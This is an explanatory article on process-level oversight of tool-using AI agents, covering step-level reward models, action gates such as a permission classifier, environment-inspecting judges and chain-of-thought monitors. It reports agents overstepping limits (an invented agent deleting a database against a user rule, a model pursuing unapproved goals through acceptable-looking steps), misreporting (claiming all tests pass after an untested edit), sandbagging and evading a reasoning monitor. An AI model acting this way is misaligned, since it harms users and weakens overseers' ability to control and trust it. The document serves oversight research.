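# Process-level oversight for tool-using AI agents: actions, state changes, omissions and lasting constraints

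## From checking written reasoning to checking what an agent does

Process-level oversight means judging each step of an AI system's work as well as the final result. Researchers developed it on language models that solve mathematics problems in writing, where a step is a line of reasoning. Many language models now also work as agents, which means they carry out a task by calling tools in a loop. They edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and update databases, sometimes for hours, and often nobody reviews a command before it runs. Each step an agent takes is an action with consequences, and much of what a supervisor needs to know about it never appears in the agent's prose.

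### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision judges or rewards work only by its final result, while process supervision does so by the steps that led there. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". For a word problem in school arithmetic, a program can provide outcome supervision by checking the result against an answer key, but process supervision needs a judge who understands the problem and reads every line.

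That extra effort protects against right answers reached through wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

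Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. They trained two kinds of reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. The outcome-supervised reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the whole solution had ended in the correct answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using labels from human annotators. The annotators read a model's solution next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it contained incorrect information or if the correct solution could no longer be reached "without undoing that step". Steps before the mark were labelled correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

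A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people. However, among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on an error and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

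Using a reward model to pick the best of 96 attempts by the imitating model reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.5% with the process reward model and 4.4% with the outcome-supervised one. The outcome-supervised model did surprisingly well, and its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer. They warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer.

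Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels (800,000, on 75,000 solutions). Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first incorrect one. Process supervision therefore added information only for incorrect solutions, where it showed the location of the first mistake. To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, used each reward model to choose one solution per problem, and graded the choice by its final answer. The process reward model's choices were correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

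The two training sets behind that result differed in size and selection, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on matched data, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better there too, at every amount of data. However, the study measured how well a reward model selects among finished solutions, and did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that writes them.

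In symbols, take a problem $x$ and a solution with steps $z_1, \ldots, z_T$. A process reward model estimates, for each step,

$$q_t = q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_t).$$

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by the product $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$, the estimated probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and a single step at 0.1 keeps the score at or below 0.1 however good the other steps are. For training, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward of a step at $r_t = \log q_t$, so the rewards for a solution sum to the logarithm of the same product. The book warns that if the scorer favours steps that merely look plausible, training against it teaches a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

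Human labels at this scale are expensive, so much of the later work in mathematics went into replacing them. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main methods. Math-Shepherd estimates the quality of a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how many end in the right answer, and OmegaPRM organises that sampling as a tree search. These labels apply to single steps, but they measure how likely a step is to lead to a good outcome, which is close to what Uesato and colleagues' outcome-supervised model predicted.

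Research then turned to agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) lists Web-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on annotated web-browsing runs, and AgentPRM, which is trained on the promise and progress of each step. The same paper cites a finding that trained process reward models do worse than ordinary prompted language models on material unlike their training data, so a scorer built for algebra is a poor candidate for judging shell commands. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for assigning credit to parts of a model's output. Of the 42 method papers it analyzed in full text, 23 dealt wholly or partly with agents and 15 with reasoning. The 42 were not a random sample, so these counts indicate only the direction of the shift.

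### The agent's loop

At each turn of the loop, the model reads its context, the text available to it, and produces an action. The action is usually a tool call, such as a request to edit a file or run a command, but it can also be a message to the user. Software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and then the next turn begins. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts short runs in bounded settings such as customer service at 5 to 30 actions, and long runs in open-ended work such as software engineering at 50 to more than 500.

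A little notation helps to keep apart things that ordinary speech runs together. For step $t$:

- $s_t$ is the environment state before the step: everything the agent's tools can alter, including files, databases, running processes and remote services.
- $a_t$ is the action.
- $o_t$ is the result that comes back, such as printed output or an error message.
- $s_{t+1}$ is the environment state after the step.

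Write $u$ for the user's request and $c_t$ for the context before step $t$, so that $c_1 = u$. With a model $\pi$ and an environment $E$, one turn of the loop is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) = E(s_t, a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

This section treats context as *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) does. In that paper, each action is a piece of code that may call several tools at once. The trajectory is the full ordered record $(u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, together with any later messages from the user. In a long session, the context can differ from the trajectory because the surrounding software may replace an overlong context with a shorter summary. This replacement is called compaction.

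An agent's trajectory does not include the states $s_t$. In written mathematics, a step changes only the text, so $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ with one more line, and anyone who reads the solution has seen the whole state. An agent's record contains only the results $o_t$, which are whatever the tools printed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, therefore defines the transcript and the outcome separately. An agent that books flights may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

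Both forms of supervision carry over to agents with this change. Outcome supervision checks the final state $s_{T+1}$, or the result of a test run on it. Process supervision judges each action $a_t$ and the change from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that their distinction applies to any sequence of actions, and that they wrote about reasoning steps only because GSM8K contains no other kind of action.

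### What changes when steps are actions

A solver can undo a wrong line of algebra by writing another line. The annotators' rule in the GSM8K study relied on this, since it counted a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it. But an agent that deletes a database table may be unable to restore it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs with human labels on each step, gives irreversible actions as the main reason for treating tool use differently from mathematics, with the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file.

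*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into its context, which one can always roll back by cutting off the text, and the state of the world, which one can roll back only in part, to an extent that depends on the action. Reading a file doesn't change the state of the world. Some actions have no exact inverse but can be compensated for, as when the agent sends a correction after a mistaken email. An action counts as irreversible if compensation is impossible or impractical.

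By that definition, irreversibility depends on the surroundings as well as the command. Deleting a database, for example, does much less harm if there is a recent backup. *Planarian* (2026) examines similar accidents, including deleted files and wrong database writes, and concludes that safe operation requires a way to restore an earlier state. Programming is better equipped than most fields to detect and undo mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that version control (software that stores successive versions of files) shows every difference, tests specify part of what the code should do, and developers can often revert a failed change. The same paper still calls verification incomplete. Version control restores only the files it tracks, and an agent with a shell can change much more than those files.

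The same command can also have different effects, because $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$ as well as on $a_t$. A judge who reads only the action therefore lacks half of what determines the effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this for code edits, using 640 edits across 224 files. An instruction to replace a line by its number overwrites the wrong text if someone has added a line above it since the agent last read the file. In the test, such edits corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error, while edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed cleanly. The files were shifted on purpose, so the 99.1% does not measure how often files shift under working agents, but the test shows that a command and its result can both look normal when the file has been damaged.

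An agent can also fail by omitting a step it should have taken. In one run that Fan and colleagues reproduce, the agent accepts a customer's claim without calling the tool that would have checked it. A scheme that attaches one label to each recorded step has no obvious place to mark the missing check. Written proofs have gaps too, but a reader can usually see that the line after the gap is unsupported, whereas every action after a missing check can look normal.

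Some experimental evidence suggests that this matters. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whole solutions, rewarded them only for the final verdict, and then tested whether they had also become better at finding the first wrong step. They improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on Fan and colleagues' agent runs, depending on the model, but the gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a final answer in mathematics usually means checking each line of the derivation, whereas an agent may fail through missing actions, insufficient evidence or aimless exploration, which may not show up as an invalid step. This is plausible, but the two sets of problems also differ in many other ways.

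All this weakens the link between a good result and a good process. Uesato and colleagues expected rewarding outcomes to induce sound steps more reliably in mathematics than elsewhere, because in other fields bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) holds that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and "must be estimated from eventual outcomes". The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong, since Fan and colleagues had people label agents' steps directly. Estimating from outcomes also defeats much of the purpose of process supervision, because an agent that skips a required check and gets lucky will earn a good score for the steps around the missing check.

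### An example trace

An invented coding session puts these difficulties together. A user asks an agent to repair a parser, the part of a program that breaks its input into meaningful pieces, because one of the project's tests is failing. The user adds three rules:

- **Rule A:** change nothing in the folder `config/`.
- **Rule B:** run the full test suite after the last edit and before committing, that is, before recording the changes in version control.
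- **Rule C:** ask before deleting data.

The session then runs as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test | The environment stays as it was |
| 2 | Edits the parser | The parser file changes |
| 3 | Runs the full test suite | All tests pass |
| between 3 and 4 | (no action by the agent) | A summary replaces the context, and rule C is not in it |
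| 4 | Runs a reset command | The command also deletes a local database |
| 5 | Edits the parser again | The parser file changes |
| 6 | Commits | Version control records the changes |
| 7 | Reports that all tests pass | The user receives the message |

The trace contains a harmful effect, a skipped step, an outdated claim and a lost rule.

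## What a judge needs to see: words, commands, results or the whole run

A judge here is any person, model or program that labels a step or a run. Whether it finds the four faults in the invented session depends on what it can read. That may be the agent's final answer, the prose and reasoning the agent writes along the way, its tool calls, the results those calls return, or the environment itself.

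| Evidence | What it reveals in the coding session | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent claims that all tests pass | The claim rests on a test run from before the last edit |
| Prose and reasoning | Why the agent ran the reset command, and whether it had rule C in mind | The agent may leave out the deletion or excuse it |
| Tool calls | The agent edited the parser after the test run and then committed, which breaks rule B | The text of the reset command need not mention a database |
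| Tool results | The tests passed at step 3 | The reset command may print nothing about the database |
| Environment | The database is gone | A judge who arrives afterwards may not know that there ever was one |

To show that step 4 broke rule C, a judge also needs the user's messages, which contain the rule, along with evidence from the environment that the database was lost and enough of the trajectory to know that the agent never asked.

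### What the final answer leaves out

The simplest arrangement gives a judge only the user's request and the agent's reply. If a faulty run and a correct one end in the same reply, this judge can't tell them apart, however capable it is. Mohammadi (2026) tested in *trajectory-judge* how much ordinary scoring hides this limit.

The test used a simulated customer-support desk with a written refund procedure, which requires the agent to check that an order is eligible before paying the refund. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then made 300 copies with one fault each. There were six types of fault, with 50 copies for each. Four of those types leave the reply unchanged.

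Let $J(\tau) = 1$ if a judge flags run $\tau$ as faulty and $0$ if it doesn't, and let $\tau_i^0$ be the correct run from which the program made the faulty run $\tau_i$. Mohammadi's measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\right],$$

the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A judge whose input is the same for $\tau_i$ and $\tau_i^0$ has an expected $\Delta$ of zero. Mohammadi built two judges on the same model, which has 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of runs that each one flagged, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

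| Runs | Judge that reads only the reply | Judge told to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, invented argument, skipped eligibility check or unauthorised amount (same reply) | 34% to 76%, depending on the type (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Agent stops early (different reply) | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Agent adds an invented promise (different reply) | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| Correct runs | 33% | 0% |

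By the usual count, the reply-only judge caught between a third and three quarters of faults that were not in its input. It did this by tending to flag certain kinds of case, so it also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. A smaller model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. It is worthless as a judge, but would look excellent if tested only on faulty runs.

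The judge needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When Mohammadi gave the larger model every step but asked only whether the reply was sound, $\Delta$ on the faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from +1.00 to +0.69. Neither judge reliably compared the reply with the record. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the run. The step-checking judge went through all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A judge of the coding session could likewise accept "all tests pass" without comparing it with the record.

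Mohammadi's percentages come from one simulated desk, two small models and artificial faults. In 60 further runs, a model drove the agent, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all of them early stops, which change the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the 47 runs that the checker passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. The zero detection rate for faults outside the judge's input does carry over to other settings, because it depends only on what the judge is shown.

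Faults that don't show in the answer also occur in real work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to average the movement speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used the speed of one fly instead. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's numerical check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

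### Judging a command before it runs

A review of a finished run comes too late to save a deleted database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate, which is a check outside the agent that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, hands the decision to software, which sorts actions into three tiers:

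- **Tools that cannot change anything**, such as file reads and text searches, run without a check. So do actions that match a narrow permission rule of the user's own.
- **File edits inside the project folder** also run without a check, because the user can review them in version control.
- **Everything else**, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action.

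In the invented session, the test run, the reset command and the commit would go to the classifier, but the edits to the parser would not. An edit to `config/` would break rule A unchecked unless the user had also entered the rule in Claude Code's permission settings. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of unmonitored file edits like these.

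The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a bare yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage can only release what the first has stopped, so it reduces false alarms and can never reduce misses. Anthropic measured both effects:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
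|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is nine cases out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% figure is much more precise because it is based on 10,000 calls, which gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

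Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision by arguing that an action is safe or that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. A separate program scans the results for these before the agent reads them. Adding the prose and results back made the classifier worse on the overstepping cases. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

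Because of this omission, if the agent cancels a computing job using a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier detects the overwriting but wrongly treats the user's remark as permission for it. Consent is harder to judge because the danger is usually visible in the command, whereas consent depends on how broadly to interpret a few casual words. A careful human reader might also hesitate. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

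### Comparing the gate with human approval

Anthropic judged a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action. The second group may be small. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% approval rate and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

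Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 110 would have got past both. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

These are the vendor's own figures, published in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans. (The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November.) The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier didn't face the questions of consent that it handles worst. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so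 it doesn't show how often either side would have stopped a harmless one. Even under these conditions, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

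Passi and Singh also criticize approval requests, but for a different reason. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the products they observed, companies tended to add confirmation prompts but neglect the knowledge and visibility that users need to answer them well. Users then take the blame for failures they were not equipped to prevent.

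On this view, the 13.6% measures people who saw a line of command text and clicked out of habit, and an informed reviewer might do much better. This fits Anthropic's own figures, which show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they want something else, so the higher rate isn't a measure of caution, but it does suggest that they read plans.

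### Effects and the environment

A human or a classifier that reads only a command can't see what is in a script the command runs. Suppose the reset command in the invented session runs a script that was in the project before the session began, and that script deletes the database. The agent may have read the script, but auto mode's classifier does not receive the results of file reads.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it is told whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, had attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by adding this kind of context. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, and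 the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, go further and let the judge read what a command does. Their system, Caper, works in five steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated working environment.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It records the files that the command changes, the protected files that it reads and the connections that it attempts.
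4. It gives a language model a short report of these effects, together with the user's task, the history of the session and the command.
5. If the model allows the command, the new state stays and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command calls a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper and in at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. On 682 tasks from an existing collection, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs under Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under the other systems.

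Auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own, so the result is weak evidence about the product Anthropic ships. The 102 tasks also favour Caper by design, because their harm is visible only to a judge that looks at effects. Caper switches the network off because restoring a saved copy does not undo anything that has left the machine. An agent whose job is to send emails or update a remote service could not work that way.

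A judge can also examine the environment after the run is over. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave one judge the trajectory. They gave another no trajectory at all, only tools for inspecting the files, accounts and pages that the agent had left behind. Both used the same model and the same definitions of harm. In 127 cases, harm had really occurred and both judges reached a verdict:

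| | Trajectory judge caught it | Trajectory judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment judge caught it** | 66 | 33 |
| **Environment judge missed it** | 10 | 18 |

An alarm from either judge would have caught 109 of the 127 (86%), compared with 76 (60%) for the trajectory judge alone and 99 (78%) for the environment judge alone. Which judge did better depended on the setting. Of 22 harms in a web browser, the environment judge caught 95% and the trajectory judge 23%. Unlike most shell commands, a click doesn't show what its effect will be. On a set of computer-use tasks with human labels, the trajectory judge was slightly ahead, 67% to 64%.

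In eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory revealed, the agent complied with a bad instruction but left the environment unchanged. The environment judge also missed a deletion, because it couldn't distinguish a file the agent had removed from one that had never existed. The lost database in the invented session poses the same problem. A later section discusses the remedy, which is to record the state before the run as well as after it.

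Setia and colleagues found that giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than keeping two judges. On the human-labelled tasks, the combined judge caught 69% of harms, compared with 77% when an alarm from either separate judge counted. In the other two settings, the difference was only one or two cases. The combined judge did worse because it made far fewer checks of its own once it had an account of what had happened. It averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge without a trajectory, even though both had the same budget.

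Using two judges also costs more and raises more false alarms. The trajectory judge flagged 6 of 86 harmless runs, while at least one of the two judges flagged 15. Setia and colleagues suggest running the environment judge once over a collection of test tasks, rather than using it for live monitoring, and turning what it finds into cheap automatic checks.

They also tested how much wording alone can sway a judge. The agent ran the same commands with the same effects, but in some runs the task opened with a statement that the work was authorised. The trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs without the statement and 1 of 6 with it, while the environment judge caught it in all 6 runs under both conditions. There were too few runs for the difference to be statistically significant. The result is consistent with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose, though hiding it would not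 have helped here because the misleading words were in the task.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Actions and effects are weaker evidence of why an agent acted. If the agent in the invented session wrote, just before step 4, that the reset would also delete the database and that this was fine, a supervisor would know that the loss was not an accident. If it wrote only that it wanted a clean start, the supervisor would suspect a mistake and check whether the summary that replaced the context had left out the rule.

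Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, calls the chance to read this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. According to Mohammadi, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues found that monitors with access to reasoning can far outperform monitors that read only actions and outputs.

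Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when a bad action looks like an honest attempt. For example, a model might deliberately do poorly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its actions would look like those of a model that lacks the ability, and only its reasoning might show that it failed on purpose.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a fragile opportunity because the model doesn't have to write down what matters. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), current models' reasoning is usually informative on tasks they can't do without it, but heavier reinforcement learning or designs that reason without text could change that. The paper proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer). It advises against training on either measure,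 because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the release of that model in September, reports a substantial fall. OpenAI compared three monitors for Astra:

- **The reasoning-only monitor** reads the inputs and the chain of thought.
- **The action-only monitor** reads the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results.
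- **The full-context monitor** reads the chain of thought together with the tool calls and their results. This is the kind that OpenAI runs on Astra in use.

OpenAI found that actions alone were incriminating enough for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, but not for subtler kinds such as sandbagging. However, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write less, and it sometimes escaped the reasoning-only monitor as a result. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the actions. Giving the monitor the full context does not fully make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that full-context monitorability is also significantly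 lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside another. The company is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by grading the chain of thought directly during training, and is still investigating what did. It concludes that developers need ways to examine a model beyond its chain of thought.

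Anthropic hides the agent's words from its judge while OpenAI relies on them, because the two judges have different jobs. Auto mode's classifier decides whether the user authorised a particular action, and a persuasive explanation can only distort that decision. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that a model is working against its instructions, and an unguarded remark may be the best sign available. Anthropic calls the methods complementary, since a model that conceals its reasoning can still propose an action that breaks a rule, and a model whose actions look harmless can reveal its intention in its reasoning. Setia and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to use separate judges for actions and reasoning, although it combined a trajectory with the environment and did not study reasoning by itself.

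### How much of the run

A gate that considers one action at a time has trouble catching harm that builds up over many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model it trained to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model took steps that could each look acceptable on their own, but it was pursuing a result that nobody would have approved. The scoring rule from written mathematics, which multiplies the scores of the steps, has the same weakness if a judge scores each step in isolation, because a run of fifty acceptable steps gets a high score whatever its result.

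OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or the system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, which a later section covers.

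To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the remaining misses as low severity. This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI says the set of situations was small, but doesn't report its size or a false-alarm rate. The replays were imperfect reconstructions, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing again, so some bad actions may be missing because the model never tried them. The situations also came from the incidents that prompted the safeguards, so they are a weak guide to new kinds of failure.

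The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it could run. A judge that rates effects would call the command harmless, while one that rates actions would not.

A judge that could in principle see the whole run may still receive a condensed version. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) started with cases that seven models had judged correctly from the original record, removed part of the record and asked the models to judge again. The models lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when a single summary action replaced several small ones, 30.9% when another agent did part of the work and its steps were hidden, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the older history. Restoring the missing parts recovered 85.5% of the lost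 verdicts.

A lost verdict in this study is either a wrong verdict or no verdict, and the difference matters in practice. Judges that answered directly tended to become wrong, while judges that had to list their evidence first tended to decline to answer, which is reasonable when the evidence is gone. Asking again recovered some verdicts, so part of the loss came from the judges' inconsistency.

Longer records also have drawbacks. Anthropic suspects that its classifier did better without prose and results partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. Even with a complete record, a judge may not notice that a step is missing, as a later section shows. The choice of which parts of the history to keep therefore matters, and the user's own words are the most important.

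When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent's record begins with the first agent's instruction, where a user's message would normally be. A judge who reads only that record will conclude that the user authorised every task. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. Compaction creates a similar problem in the invented session. If the judge reads the agent's shortened context after step 3, neither the judge nor the agent can see rule C, so neither can tell that the reset command at step 4 breaks it.

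## Dividing an agent's work into steps and labelling each action

A real record isn't divided into numbered steps as the invented session is. An agent can put several tool calls in one message. One call can be a shell line with several commands, and one command can start a script that changes many files. Whoever sets up the labelling has to decide which of these counts as a step. If one message repairs a function and deletes a folder, a single label for the message will be wrong about one of the two.

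Fan and colleagues' AgentProcessBench gives each message one label, so parallel calls in the same message share it. *DeltaTTG* (2026), which reuses their runs to predict how much work remains, counts every text block and tool call separately. Labelling by message works worst when calls depend on each other, because one label can't record which branches went wrong. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) contains 10,626 test cases covering 14 types of error for agents that make calls in parallel, where a mistake can spread through the branches that depend on it.

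For oversight, the tool call is usually the better unit, because a gate allows or refuses tool calls. Shell lines often need to be split further, but splitting doesn't help with scripts. For those, a judge has to compare the environment before and after the script runs, which the next section covers.

### From raw commands to typed actions

Claude Code issues named tool calls such as Read and Edit, whereas Mini-SWE-Agent, a small open-source coding agent, types everything as shell commands. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, wanted to compare 1,200 runs of the two, so they gave every step one or two labels from a shared list of 18. The list has five categories:

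| Category | What its labels cover |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reading or searching the folder structure, source code, tests or documentation |
| Modification | Editing code to fix the issue, writing tests or tools, creating files, removing files the agent made earlier |
| Verification | Running existing tests, running the agent's own scripts, reviewing the change |
| Git | Every command to Git, the version-control program, except the one that displays changes |
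| Other | Submitting the work, inspecting the machine, reasoning without a tool, delegating to another agent, anything else |

Named tools map directly to these labels. Shell lines take four stages:

1. Rules remove wrappers such as `timeout`, which only limits how long another command may run, and split the line at `&&`, `;` and the pipe symbol.
2. They drop fragments that only change folder or set a variable, such as `cd` and `export`.
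3. They classify each remaining command by its name and target. `grep` is a search, and the path shows whether the agent searched code, tests or documentation. `sed -i` is an edit. A test runner counts as running existing tests or the agent's own, depending on the file it runs.
4. If any command matches no rule, a language model (GPT-5.1) reads the agent's stated thought, the commands and the definitions, and picks at most two labels.

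The model handled 7.26% of steps overall. It handled 31.17% for one of the four combinations of agent and model, and less than 2% for each of the others.

Suppose the agent in the invented session had made its second edit, tested it and committed it in one line:

`cd /project && sed -i 's/old/new/' parser.py && timeout 60 pytest; git commit -am "Fix parser"`

| Fragment | What the rules do | Label |
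|---|---|---|
| `cd /project` | Drop it, because it only changes folder | None |
| `sed -i 's/old/new/' parser.py` | Recognise an edit to an existing project file | Code edit |
| `timeout 60 pytest` | Remove the time limit, leaving `pytest` | Existing tests |
| `git commit -am "Fix parser"` | Recognise a Git command | Git |

The line contains three actions worth labelling, but the scheme allows only two labels per call, so one action goes unlabelled. The split also discards the operators between the commands. A command after `&&` runs only if the one before it succeeded, but a command after `;` runs regardless, so this agent would commit even if the tests failed. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` would prevent that but leave the labels unchanged.

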